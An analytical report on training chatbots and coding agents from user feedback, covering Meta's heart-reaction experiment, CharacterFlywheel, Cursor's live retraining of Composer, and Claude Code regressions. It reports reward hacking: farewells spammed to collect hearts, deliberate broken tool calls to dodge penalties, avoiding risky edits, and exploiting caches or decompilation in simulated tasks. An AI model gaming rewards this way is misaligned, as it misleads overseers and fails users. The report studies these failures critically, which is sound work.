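The experiments by Shapira and colleagues measure agreement, but not whether anyone would find the replies flattering. This limitation applies less to the Meta study, which separates warranted from unwarranted agreement and checked its judge against human labels. But those labels came from researchers and other experts, so they don't show how users would have perceived the replies either.

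Batzner and colleagues reviewed studies from 2022 to 2024, and some later studies do involve users. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships with others. This finding supports the call to study people, but also shows why their perceptions can't be the only test. Jiang and colleagues describe another 2026 study, in which Sabour and colleagues had people consult GPT-4o-based advisers with a hidden objective. The odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

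## Emoji reactions as a training signal at Meta

Meta has run a test that isolates the effect of training on heart emojis, while OpenAI hasn't published one for its thumbs signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much the training rewarded hearts, then tested them with users of the Meta AI chatbot. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 generations of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They concluded that users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct training reward.

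### Why Meta chose hearts

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to add a heart. Han and colleagues call this implicit feedback, but it counts as explicit in this report because it is deliberate. They wanted a signal from users because paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines, which may not match what users want. The signal had to be plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction.

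To check the last of these, they looked at retention, meaning whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They controlled for how many messages users sent and how often users generated images on that first day.

| First-day feedback, if 10 percentage points higher | Change in the odds of staying |
|---|---|
| Hearts | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

If 30% of new users normally stay, odds that are 8% higher would mean that 31.6% stay.

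This is weak evidence that getting more hearts would keep more users. People who give hearts may already like the chatbot, in which case getting more hearts from them wouldn't change whether they return. Users also gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, and the largest increase in the experiment raised that to 0.128%. If the table refers to hearts per message, that increase would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%, even if hearts caused people to stay. Han and colleagues report how often users gave hearts in the live test, but not whether they came back.

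### Predicting which replies get hearts

A random million messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts, too few to train a reward model well. The team built a training set of a million examples in which 100,000 had hearts. Finding that many hearts takes about 100 million messages at the usual rate. Meta had enough traffic for this. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that almost a billion people used Meta AI each month.

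Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and whether it got a heart. A reply without a heart counted as a negative example, although most people who like a reply probably don't react to it.

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on this set and tested it on 5,000 later conversations. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the reply with the heart higher 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals low scores. Its scores also aren't realistic probabilities. They averaged 2.2% for the baseline version, probably because hearts were overrepresented in training.

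The scores were still good for comparing models. Han and colleagues had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change in hearts in its A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, though even 0.80 is strong. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that would reduce hearts, alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

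None of the ten versions had been trained to get hearts, so the correlation may not hold for models that have.

### A live test of three versions

The three versions started from the same Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Training used one reward model for helpfulness, one for safety and one for hearts, each with its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and was trained on the one with the highest score, while a KL penalty limited how far it could move from the starting model. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

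| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Live hearts compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
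| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

This works out to about 1,000 hearts per million messages for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The 95% interval for the gain is 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version and 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive one.

These intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if every message were independent, when one user may send many. The 28% gain would almost certainly remain significant after a correction, since its standard error would have to triple to change that. The 9.7% gain would no longer be significant if its standard error rose by just 8%.

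Han and colleagues describe the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because scores from this kind of reward model have no natural zero. The difference between two Bradley–Terry scores can instead be converted into the probability that an annotator would prefer one reply to the other. The aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means that an annotator would choose the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version.

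The paper's claim that heart reactions rose by up to 28% while helpfulness and safety held steady is too generous. The version with the 28% gain lost the most helpfulness, and both versions trained on hearts had slightly more safety violations than the baseline.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The aggressive version overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and it said goodbye every time.

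Both versions trained on heart reactions also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question as the baseline did. Han and colleagues count only the aggressive version as visibly reward hacking, since they didn't see the moderate one repeat its farewells. But the moderate version said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, so it had apparently begun to change in the same way.

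Farewells explain only a small part of the extra hearts. Per million messages, the aggressive version got about 280 more hearts than the baseline and produced about 20,800 more messages containing "bye". If each of those messages was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts.

Most of the gain probably came from the chatbot's tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The length of its replies hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Some users may have been better off with a warmer chatbot, but we can't tell from the number of hearts, because the chatbot was trained to get more of them.

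Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a reply for predicted heart reactions only when it also gets a high helpfulness score. In their experiment, the model that predicted hearts had its own set of prompts, so a reply that said goodbye could apparently score well on those prompts without being helpful.

### How CharacterFlywheel selects conversations

Meta's AI characters are meant more for entertainment and companionship than for answering questions. Meta tested the first seven versions of the model behind them before a public launch in July 2024 and deployed eight more by April 2025. Meta aimed to increase engagement, which Nie and colleagues measured over a week in two ways. Breadth is the average share of periods, such as days, in which a user engaged with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among users who engaged.

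Depth can rise even when a model gets worse. Suppose five users send 20 messages a week and five send 2, for an average of 11. If the five light users leave because the model got worse, the average among those who remain rises to 20. Breadth would fall, so a team needs both measures.

Meta's characters have too many conversations to train on them all, so the team selects some in three stages. It first removes conversations that fail privacy or safety checks. Next, it uses a model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and removes near-duplicates. Finally, it adjusts the mix so that at least 10% of the examples are the first turn of a conversation and no character accounts for more than 3%. The team also balances language, region, conversation length, difficulty and the user's purpose, either to match live traffic or to meet a chosen target.

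A character with 20% of live conversations would therefore supply at most 3% of the training data. This stops the model from learning mostly from a few popular characters.

Training on prompts from conversations with the latest model gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than training on prompts from conversations with earlier versions.

### Why annotators' choices became the main reward

Trained annotators read the selected conversations, or chat with a character themselves, and choose the more engaging of two replies. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. The team removes pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't simply learn to give higher scores to replies that are longer or have more emojis.

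The annotators' choices train the main reward model. Separate models predict whether a user will continue within ten minutes, react with a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. Nie and colleagues gave these models a smaller role because user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, while Meta could control the quality and mix of the annotators' comparisons.

The annotators' choices were also hard to predict. A reward model trained on data up to 18 November 2024 matched 54.6% of their choices in the next batch of interactive chats, dated 29 December (guessing would have matched 50%). After the team added that batch to the training data, a new reward model reached 66.9%. The earlier model had apparently learned little that applied to chats six weeks later.

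Disagreement between annotators can also hide progress. In another experiment, three annotators judged each pair. When the team tested the reward model against one randomly chosen annotator per pair, its accuracy stayed at about 59% to 60% during training. On pairs where all three agreed, accuracy rose from about 67% to 71%.

### How version 12 failed

Before releasing a new version, Meta calculates its win rate, which is how often the reward model rates the new version's replies higher than the previous version's on the same prompts. A rate of 50% means that neither version is rated higher more often. Meta calculates separate win rates for user traffic and for internal traffic, which comes from annotators, researchers and content specialists talking with the model.

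Version 12, released in November 2024, had a win rate of 70.7% on user traffic but 43.7% on internal traffic. In the A/B test, breadth rose by 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9% (95% interval: −5.6% to −0.2%).

Nie and colleagues think that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book, a textbook on training with human feedback, lists three sources of error that the researcher John Schulman described in 2023. A reward model can't fit people's preferences perfectly, it can overfit the examples it learned from, and training can optimize too hard for a high score. Version 12 looks like a combination of the last two. Its replies scored well on the kind of traffic the reward model had learned from but lost that advantage on other traffic.

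Nie and colleagues also say that excessive emoji use spiked in versions 11 and 12, but the published results don't clearly support this. Emojis appeared in 20.2% of version 10's replies, 15.9% of version 11's and 16.7% of version 12's, and version 11 was one of the most successful releases.

### How much evidence supports the 65% rule

After this failure, Meta decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, and to treat a large gap between the two rates as a warning. The table shows all eight versions released after the launch.

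| Version | Win rate, internal traffic | Win rate, user traffic | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.38% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.41% | +5.0% |

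On user traffic, versions 11, 12 and 14 exceeded the 65% limit. Two of these three produced the largest gains in breadth of any release. Nie and colleagues cite versions 13 to 15 as support for the limit, writing that they stayed within it and did well, but version 14 exceeded it.

A second reward model, which compares two replies directly instead of scoring each separately, gives the rule more support. It put version 12 at 66.8% and version 14 at 64.0%. But its results cover only the last four versions, and the 70.7% that prompted the rule came from the first model. Elsewhere in the paper, the limit is 70%, which only version 12 exceeded. Because only one of the eight versions failed, it is easy to find a limit that fits the results, but there is no way to know whether that limit would catch the next failure.

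A strict limit could also hold back good versions. Excluding version 12, versions with higher win rates on user traffic tended to have larger gains in breadth (correlation 0.85). That correlation is based on only seven versions, and some of their gains came from other changes to the product. For example, version 9 began making images when users asked for them, and version 10 began making them when the model predicted an image would help.

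The gap between the two win rates separates version 12 more clearly, at 27 points compared with 10.8 for version 14 and less than 6 for the rest. A large gap is also easier to justify as a warning, because a real improvement should usually show up in both kinds of traffic. But version 12 is the only failure that supports using the gap this way.

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth. In the table, breadth increased in seven versions and depth in seven, but only six versions improved both, and several of the increases were small enough to be due to chance.

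### Four biases in users' reactions

With version 12, Meta also changed how it used the models that predict users' reactions. In a small study, scores from the models that predict continuing and thumbs-ups trended upwards from version 7 to version 12, so the failure apparently did not show up in them. Nie and colleagues found four biases in such models that training can easily exploit.

One problem is delayed feedback. Users often leave a clarifying question without a reaction, then give a thumbs-up to the answer that follows. A model trained on these reactions learns to favor long answers over clarifying questions. If the online shop trained its agent this way, the agent might issue a refund without asking whether the grinder had arrived broken.

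Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them a good night. The reward model therefore learns to favour flattery, which Nie and colleagues compare to ChatGPT's sycophancy. This timing probably also explains the farewells in the heart experiment.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differs between uses, such as romantic role-playing and image generation, so a model can appear fairly accurate without measuring the quality of replies. For example, role-playing and image generation might each get 100 reactions, with 90 positive for role-playing and 50 for image generation. A model that gave every role-playing reply the same score, and every image generation reply the same lower score, would rank a liked reply above a disliked one 74% of the time, counting ties as half.

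Hearts cluster in conversations about topics such as personal writing and bonding with the AI, which could explain part of the 85% that Han and colleagues report for their heart model. This clustering can't explain the 0.95 correlation, because all ten versions answered the same prompts.

The remaining bias comes from earlier turns. If a user has already written that the chatbot is wonderful, the reward model may predict a thumbs-up whatever the chatbot writes next. Every possible reply then gets a high score, so training does little to favor good replies over bad ones.

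Because of these biases and version 12's failure, Nie and colleagues stopped using predicted reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Their wording suggests, but doesn't explicitly state, that version 12 was trained on such a reward. They now use predictions of whether a user will continue or give a thumbs-up only to help rank candidate replies, and the best replies become training examples if they score above a set threshold. This still favours replies with high predictions, but the model can't keep adjusting to the predictions throughout reinforcement learning.

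A model may keep a bias even after it is removed from the reward. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so using emojis couldn't earn a higher score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the model copying the style of earlier turns, so they also clean up the conversations used as prompts.

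### How far the two papers disagree

Han and colleagues conclude that hearts are a solid proxy for satisfaction and that training on them works if their weight is small enough. Nie and colleagues would keep user reactions out of the direct reward. The two teams worked on different products and mostly used different reactions, and neither compared the two approaches on the same users. Each conclusion could therefore be right for its own product.

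CharacterFlywheel had a better way to detect failed training than the heart experiment did. It trained mainly on annotators' preferences and then measured users' behaviour, so version 12 could get a high reward and still do badly in the A/B test. The heart experiment used hearts as both the reward and the measure of success, as OpenAI's April 2025 test did with thumbs-ups.

Using annotators may also reduce sycophancy, which Interconnects links to people judging answers to their own prompts. But Meta's annotators still judge answers to their own prompts when they chat with a character. They choose the more engaging reply whether or not they wrote the prompt, and that reply may not be the more accurate one or the better one for the user.

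### Whether engagement is a sound goal

Social conversation has no correct answers to check replies against, but Nie and colleagues present engagement as something a team can measure and improve. They argue that improving it needn't make a model worse at following instructions. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. However, version 7 scored 50.5% on a benchmark of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was built from. Meta might reasonably accept that drop in a character meant for company.

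In remarks quoted by Willison (2025), Zuckerberg argued more broadly for learning from users, saying that Meta was guided by what people report valuing and by their "revealed preferences", meaning what their behaviour suggests they want. He distrusted public benchmarks because he thought they were easy to game, and said Meta's staff had found it relatively easy to tune a version of Llama 4 Maverick to rank near the top of the Arena leaderboard. Platformer's *The AIs are trying too hard to be your friend* mentions a theory that Meta had done this by making the model flatter the testers. Measuring the behaviour of a product's own users doesn't prevent flattery, as OpenAI's April 2025 update showed.

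Zuckerberg also sees an unmet need for company. FlowingData (2025) quotes him as saying that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15, and that AI probably won't replace in-person connections. A reporter for 404 Media had to guess which study the figures came from. Even if the figures are correct, someone who wants more friends may not want more time with a chatbot.

Critics doubt that using a chatbot more means benefiting more. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that chatbots used for emotional support put the next interaction ahead of users' long-term well-being. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) traces several kinds of harm to training that rewards engagement, agreement and satisfaction. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) accept that companions might benefit people substantially, but list badly chosen training goals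 as a possible cause of reduced autonomy and poorer relationships with others. They offer these links as hypotheses for others to test.

Revealed preferences are a poor guide when people act against their own wishes. Someone who stays up chatting until 2 a.m. may wish the next day that she had gone to bed. Her messages would still count towards both breadth and depth. A company that treated every message as a benefit would misread them, even if it cared only about her welfare.

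Meta's two kinds of signal also encourage opposite behavior in a chatbot. Training on hearts taught it to end conversations early and ask fewer questions, while a reward for continuing encourages it to prolong them. According to Slashdot's *AI Chatbots Are 'Juicing Engagement' Instead of Being Useful, Instagram Co-founder Warns*, Kevin Systrom accused AI companies of pestering people with follow-up questions to increase use. Neither a heart nor another message reliably shows whether a follow-up question helped the user or wasted their time.

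Engagement can also rise without any improvement in the conversation. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* describes a project to have characters message users first, partly to improve "re-engagement and user retention". The Decoder reports that a character could do so only if the user had sent at least five messages within 14 days, and could send only one follow-up. A user who opens the app to reply would add to breadth, even if she found the message annoying.

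Meta has faced similar objections to its social media. In the summer of 2026 it agreed to an $18 billion settlement with US states over child safety. The Associated Press's *A Reckoning on Social Media Addiction Came Late for Many Kids* (2026) reports that concerns about social media had centred on how much time children spent on it and the effects on their mental health. Meta's *An Open Letter to TikTok and YouTube* (2026) presents the agreement as building on the company's earlier efforts to support teenagers. The case is a reason to check for harm from Meta's characters separately from time spent, though it isn't evidence that they harm anyone.

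Meta could easily add some of these checks. It could run *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companion-like behaviour, on every new version to identify replies that encourage a user to keep talking beyond what her question needs, and replies that direct her to another person. The measures published for CharacterFlywheel cover refusals, formatting, tone and instructions, but not sycophancy, loneliness or well-being, and a rise in positive sentiment counts as an improvement. The A/B tests lasted seven days. In a longer test, Meta could ask users after a month whether they felt less lonely and were glad of the time they had spent chatting, then compare the answers between versions.

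## Cursor's retraining of a coding agent on live sessions

A programmer who dislikes an agent's code will usually delete it or ask for a correction, so her next actions may be better evidence of its quality than a heart reaction. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes a system that learns from these actions. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, and in March 2026 it was retraining Composer, its own model for that agent, as often as every five hours.

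### From a user's response to a new model

Software in the editor records what users do after the agent replies, and Cursor converts these actions into rewards. Each training cycle uses billions of tokens from sessions with the current version of Composer. Reinforcement learning on these rewards produces a new checkpoint, or saved state of the model. Cursor runs the checkpoint on its test suites and releases it if it finds no significant regressions. The company first used this method on Tab, its autocomplete feature.

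Jackson and colleagues don't give the formula for the reward. It probably resembles two measures that Heule and Katz describe for Cursor's A/B tests in *Continually improving our agent harness*. One is the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's codebase after set intervals. For the other, a language model reads the user's next message and judges whether she was satisfied. A request for the next feature suggests that the agent did its job, while a pasted error report suggests that it didn't. Both measures can mislead. For example, a developer may delete good code because her plans changed, or keep bad code because she never read it.

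The main test suite, CursorBench, uses tasks from the sessions of Cursor's own engineers. A tool traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which gives each task a realistic prompt and a known solution (Jain, 2026, *How we compare model quality in Cursor*). The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a median prompt length of 390 characters and a median solution size of 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two versions of SWE-bench.

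Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, which can imitate the computer fairly well but not the person using it. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Training on live sessions uses the real environment and real users.

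### Why the data has to be fresh and plentiful

Jackson and colleagues want on-policy data, meaning data from the model they are currently training, partly to avoid overcorrecting. Suppose Composer adds long comments to 40% of its edits, and users delete many of them. One update cuts the figure to 10%, which users are happy with. If the next update reused the old sessions, it would cut comments further even though users were no longer objecting.

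Even fresh data is noisy. If the reward for each session were +1 or −1, about equally often, and a change in the agent's behavior would raise the average by 0.02, 100 sessions would be too few to detect the improvement, because the average would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.2. With 40,000 sessions, the margin would be about ±0.01. In simulated training, Cursor can have the model attempt the same task several times and compare the results, but a live user normally responds to only one attempt, so live training needs large batches to make progress.

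### What the A/B test measured

Cursor tested live training on Composer 1.5 with people using Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but Cursor didn't publish confidence intervals, sample sizes or starting rates, or say whether the percentages are relative changes. If users kept 80% of edits before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring the figure to 81.8%, and a rise of 2.28 percentage points to 82.3%.

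Detecting changes this small takes many sessions. If 20% of sessions had a dissatisfied follow-up and the rate fell by a relative 3.13%, to about 19.4%, a test would need roughly 63,000 sessions per version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Cursor may well have that much traffic, but readers can't check how precise its results are.

The first two measures also seem close to what the training rewarded, as in OpenAI's April 2025 test and Meta's heart experiment, which is a weakness. Latency is more independent of the reward, though an agent can get faster by doing less. Jain writes that Cursor looks for consistent movement across several proxies instead of optimising for one. This helps only if the proxies don't all fail in the same way, but an agent that attempted fewer risky edits might improve all three.

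### Broken tool calls that avoided a penalty

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task.

Invented numbers show why this worked. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. If the chance of success is p, an honest attempt has an expected reward of

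p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

| Chance of success | Honest attempt | Broken call, if discarded | Broken call, if counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |

When broken calls are discarded, the agent gets a higher expected reward by breaking the call whenever its chance of success is below 50%. Harsher penalties for failure make the problem worse. With a reward of −3 for failure, the threshold would rise to 75%.

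A discarded example doesn't change the weights, so Composer never received a direct reward for a broken call. But each penalty for a failed attempt made genuine attempts at similar tasks less likely, and so made the alternatives, including broken calls, more likely.

This kind of hack can also raise the recorded success rate. Suppose 600 of 1,000 tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and 400 are hard, with a 30% success rate. An agent that attempts every task succeeds on 660, or 66%. If it instead makes a broken tool call on every hard task and Cursor discards those examples, the recorded rate rises to 90%, even though the agent has completed only 540 tasks.

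Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, an honest attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success. Across the 1,000 tasks, honest attempts would average 0.32, compared with 0.08 for the hack.

The fix could discourage the model from using a good tool if it penalised the model for errors it didn't cause. Heule and Katz describe how Cursor sorts tool errors by cause, for example separating invalid arguments from a vendor's outage. A team could use the same categories to penalise only the model's own mistakes.

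### Questions in place of risky edits

Part of Composer's reward came from its edits, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues write that a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask instead of editing never reversed. Without intervention, Composer would have edited less and less.

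The share of edits that users keep wouldn't reveal that an agent is avoiding risky edits, because avoiding them can raise that share. Suppose an agent edits code in 900 of 1,000 sessions and users keep its work in 720 of them, or 80%. If it avoids the riskiest edits and changes code in only 500 sessions, users might keep its work in 450 of them, or 90%, even though the number of sessions with kept work has fallen by more than a third.

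Cursor caught the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, then changed the reward to stabilise that rate. The published A/B results don't include the editing rate, so some of the gain in kept edits could have come from Composer attempting fewer risky edits.

Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one could miss a gradual decline. If every update reduced the editing rate by 0.5%, no single comparison would look alarming, but with an update every five hours, the rate would fall by about 29% in two weeks. A team should also compare new checkpoints with one from several weeks earlier.

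Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they changed the reward. One possibility is to charge 0.1 for each question and also count the result of the edit that follows. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time when it understands the request and always fails when it misunderstands:

| Request | Edit immediately | Ask, then edit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Two equally likely meanings | −0.1 | 0.7 |

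The agent would then have a reason to ask about the ambiguous request and to carry out the clear one. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes separate offline tests of how the model handles ambiguous prompts and whether it avoids editing code when the user only asked a question. Testing also needs clear requests that call for an edit.

### Whether real users make hacks harder to sustain

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but is also more likely to be caught, because real users are trying to get something done. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. They write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

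That conclusion follows if the reward matches what users want, but a hack is possible only where the two differ. Users might still expose the difference by complaining or leaving, though there is little sign that they did in the two cases Cursor describes. People may have been annoyed when a broken call ended their task, but Cursor was discarding those examples, and a polite question might not have annoyed anyone. Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring with catching the fall in edits but don't explain how they found the broken calls.

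Monitoring can also catch hacks in simulated training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a codebase. In one case, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode (converted compiled code back into readable form) to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these workarounds with agents that help monitor training. While training Composer 2, staff had also noticed the model writing long chains of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal.

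Real users provide evidence missing from a simulation. But they have to put up with a hack until someone notices it, whereas a hack caught in simulation before release affects no customers.

### Harms that appear after the reward

Suppose a developer asks for a search box on an online shop's website. The agent writes code that inserts the customer's search text directly into a database command. The search works, so the developer keeps the edit and the agent gets a good reward. Nobody discovers the flaw until seven months later, when an attacker types a command into the box and copies the customer records.

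Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Waiting longer would reveal more faults, but training needs data from a recent version of the model. With a release every five hours, a two-day wait would mean training on data from a model nine or ten versions old, and a one-month wait would mean a model 144 versions old.

Outcomes that take longer to appear are therefore more useful for checking the agent than for retraining it every five hours. A study summarised by Cursor found a slight decrease in bug fixes and no significant change in how often developers reverted merged code. These results are mildly reassuring about coding agents, but the study didn't test live retraining, and developers revert only the faults they find.

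Offline tests can check for known security flaws before users discover them. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* names targeted evaluations of intent, instruction-following, eager editing, code quality and interruptions, but none specifically for security.

Feedback will also arrive more slowly as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. They think this feedback will be clearer because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. But if a developer who used to respond 12 times a day responds only twice, collecting the same number of judgments takes six times as long. A single judgment on hundreds of tool calls also makes it hard to tell which call caused a problem.

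For Composer 2.5, Cursor addressed part of this problem by training on feedback at the step where the model made a mistake. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then recovers, the error hardly affects its final reward. Cursor inserts a hint at that step, such as a list of available tools, which changes the probabilities of the model's next output. It then trains the model towards those probabilities without the hint. This can correct mistakes that Cursor already recognises, but it can't replace a user's judgment of whether the finished work was what she wanted.

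### Later models and the use of customers' data

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Its announcements of Composer 2.5 and two later models, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7, don't mention rewards from live users, though Cursor may still use such rewards. *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes reinforcement learning weighted towards problems that take many hours, where user feedback would be slowest.

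Cursor has continued to train on users' sessions in another form. According to its *Introducing Grok 4.5*, it trained that model jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents.

The training data also accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's codebase, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor left the CursorBench score out of its announcement and removed the codebase from the training data for future models. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* had claimed that using real sessions instead of public code completely avoided such contamination. Outsiders can't easily check CursorBench results, since even Epoch AI takes its scores from Cursor's leaderboard.

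Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that the company may train its models on users' code, prompts and editor actions only when Privacy Mode is off. It doesn't explain that users' actions may become rewards or that the model may change several times a day. Cursor's *Privacy and data* adds that Privacy Mode is on by default for teams and that administrators can prevent members from turning it off.

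The live rewards therefore probably come mainly from individuals, although teams may also use the resulting model. If teams want different things from the agent than individuals do, retraining may help them less. Jackson and colleagues also hope to tailor Composer to particular organisations, which would presumably have to allow training on their data.

Users may also care which companies can train on their sessions. In its undated Slack app directory listing, Cursor promises that data stored with Privacy Mode off is "never for third-party training". But Cursor trained Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI before Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had acquired it. Whether this was consistent with the promise depends on when Cursor made it and whether a joint training partner counts as a third party. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI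 Training* reports that engineers raised a separate concern while Cursor was developing a personal agent called Grok Bot. An investigation alone doesn't establish that any confidential data reached SpaceX.

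## Claude Code in 2026: users noticed what the tests missed

Feedback from coding sessions can also alert developers to problems. In March and April 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become careless and forgetful, but Anthropic's own tests showed no such problem at first. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, explained that three changes to the software around the model had each made the agent worse for some users.

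| | Less reasoning by default | Deleted reasoning | Shorter replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 4 March to 7 April | 26 March to 10 April | 16 to 20 April |
| Reason | Long delays and high token use | Cost and delay when users returned to idle sessions | A new model that wrote too much |
| Results before release | Slightly worse work, much less delay | Passed code reviews and tests | No regressions in several weeks of testing |
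| Effect | Users found the agent less intelligent | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices | Worse coding |
| How Anthropic found it | Users' complaints | Users' reports, then over a week of debugging | Removing prompt lines and running more tests |

### A default that followed complaints about delay

Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons. More reasoning generally improves the work, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, the default was high. Some users reported that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default and explained the change in a dialog box.

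Users soon wrote that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium. That is weak evidence that they preferred it, since people often keep a default without thinking. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News (as bcherny) that medium was a "sweet spot" for most users. One person replied that he hadn't noticed the change until the quality of his results collapsed, and that he lost about a day's work as a result. After more complaints, Anthropic changed the default back to high.

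The first complaints had come from people who suffered long delays. People who benefited from the extra reasoning had no reason to complain until they lost it. Whichever default the team chooses, it will hear mostly from users who would be better off with the other one. Suppose long delays trouble 50 of every 1,000 users, while another 100 do work that needs high effort. The team will hear from the 50 if the default is high effort and from the 100 if it is medium.

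A complaint can also have more than one remedy. If users think a program has frozen, showing them that it is still working may help as much as reducing its reasoning. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists two improvements of this kind, on 14 and 15 April, a week after the company began restoring high effort.

Users may since have started complaining about cost again. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in late May with high effort as the default (Anthropic, 2026). A third-party guide, mcp.directory's *Claude Code Effort Levels Explained (2026)* (2026), describes a user's complaint in June that Claude Code had become five times more expensive, and links the complaint to the new model and its default.

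### Reasoning deleted after an idle hour

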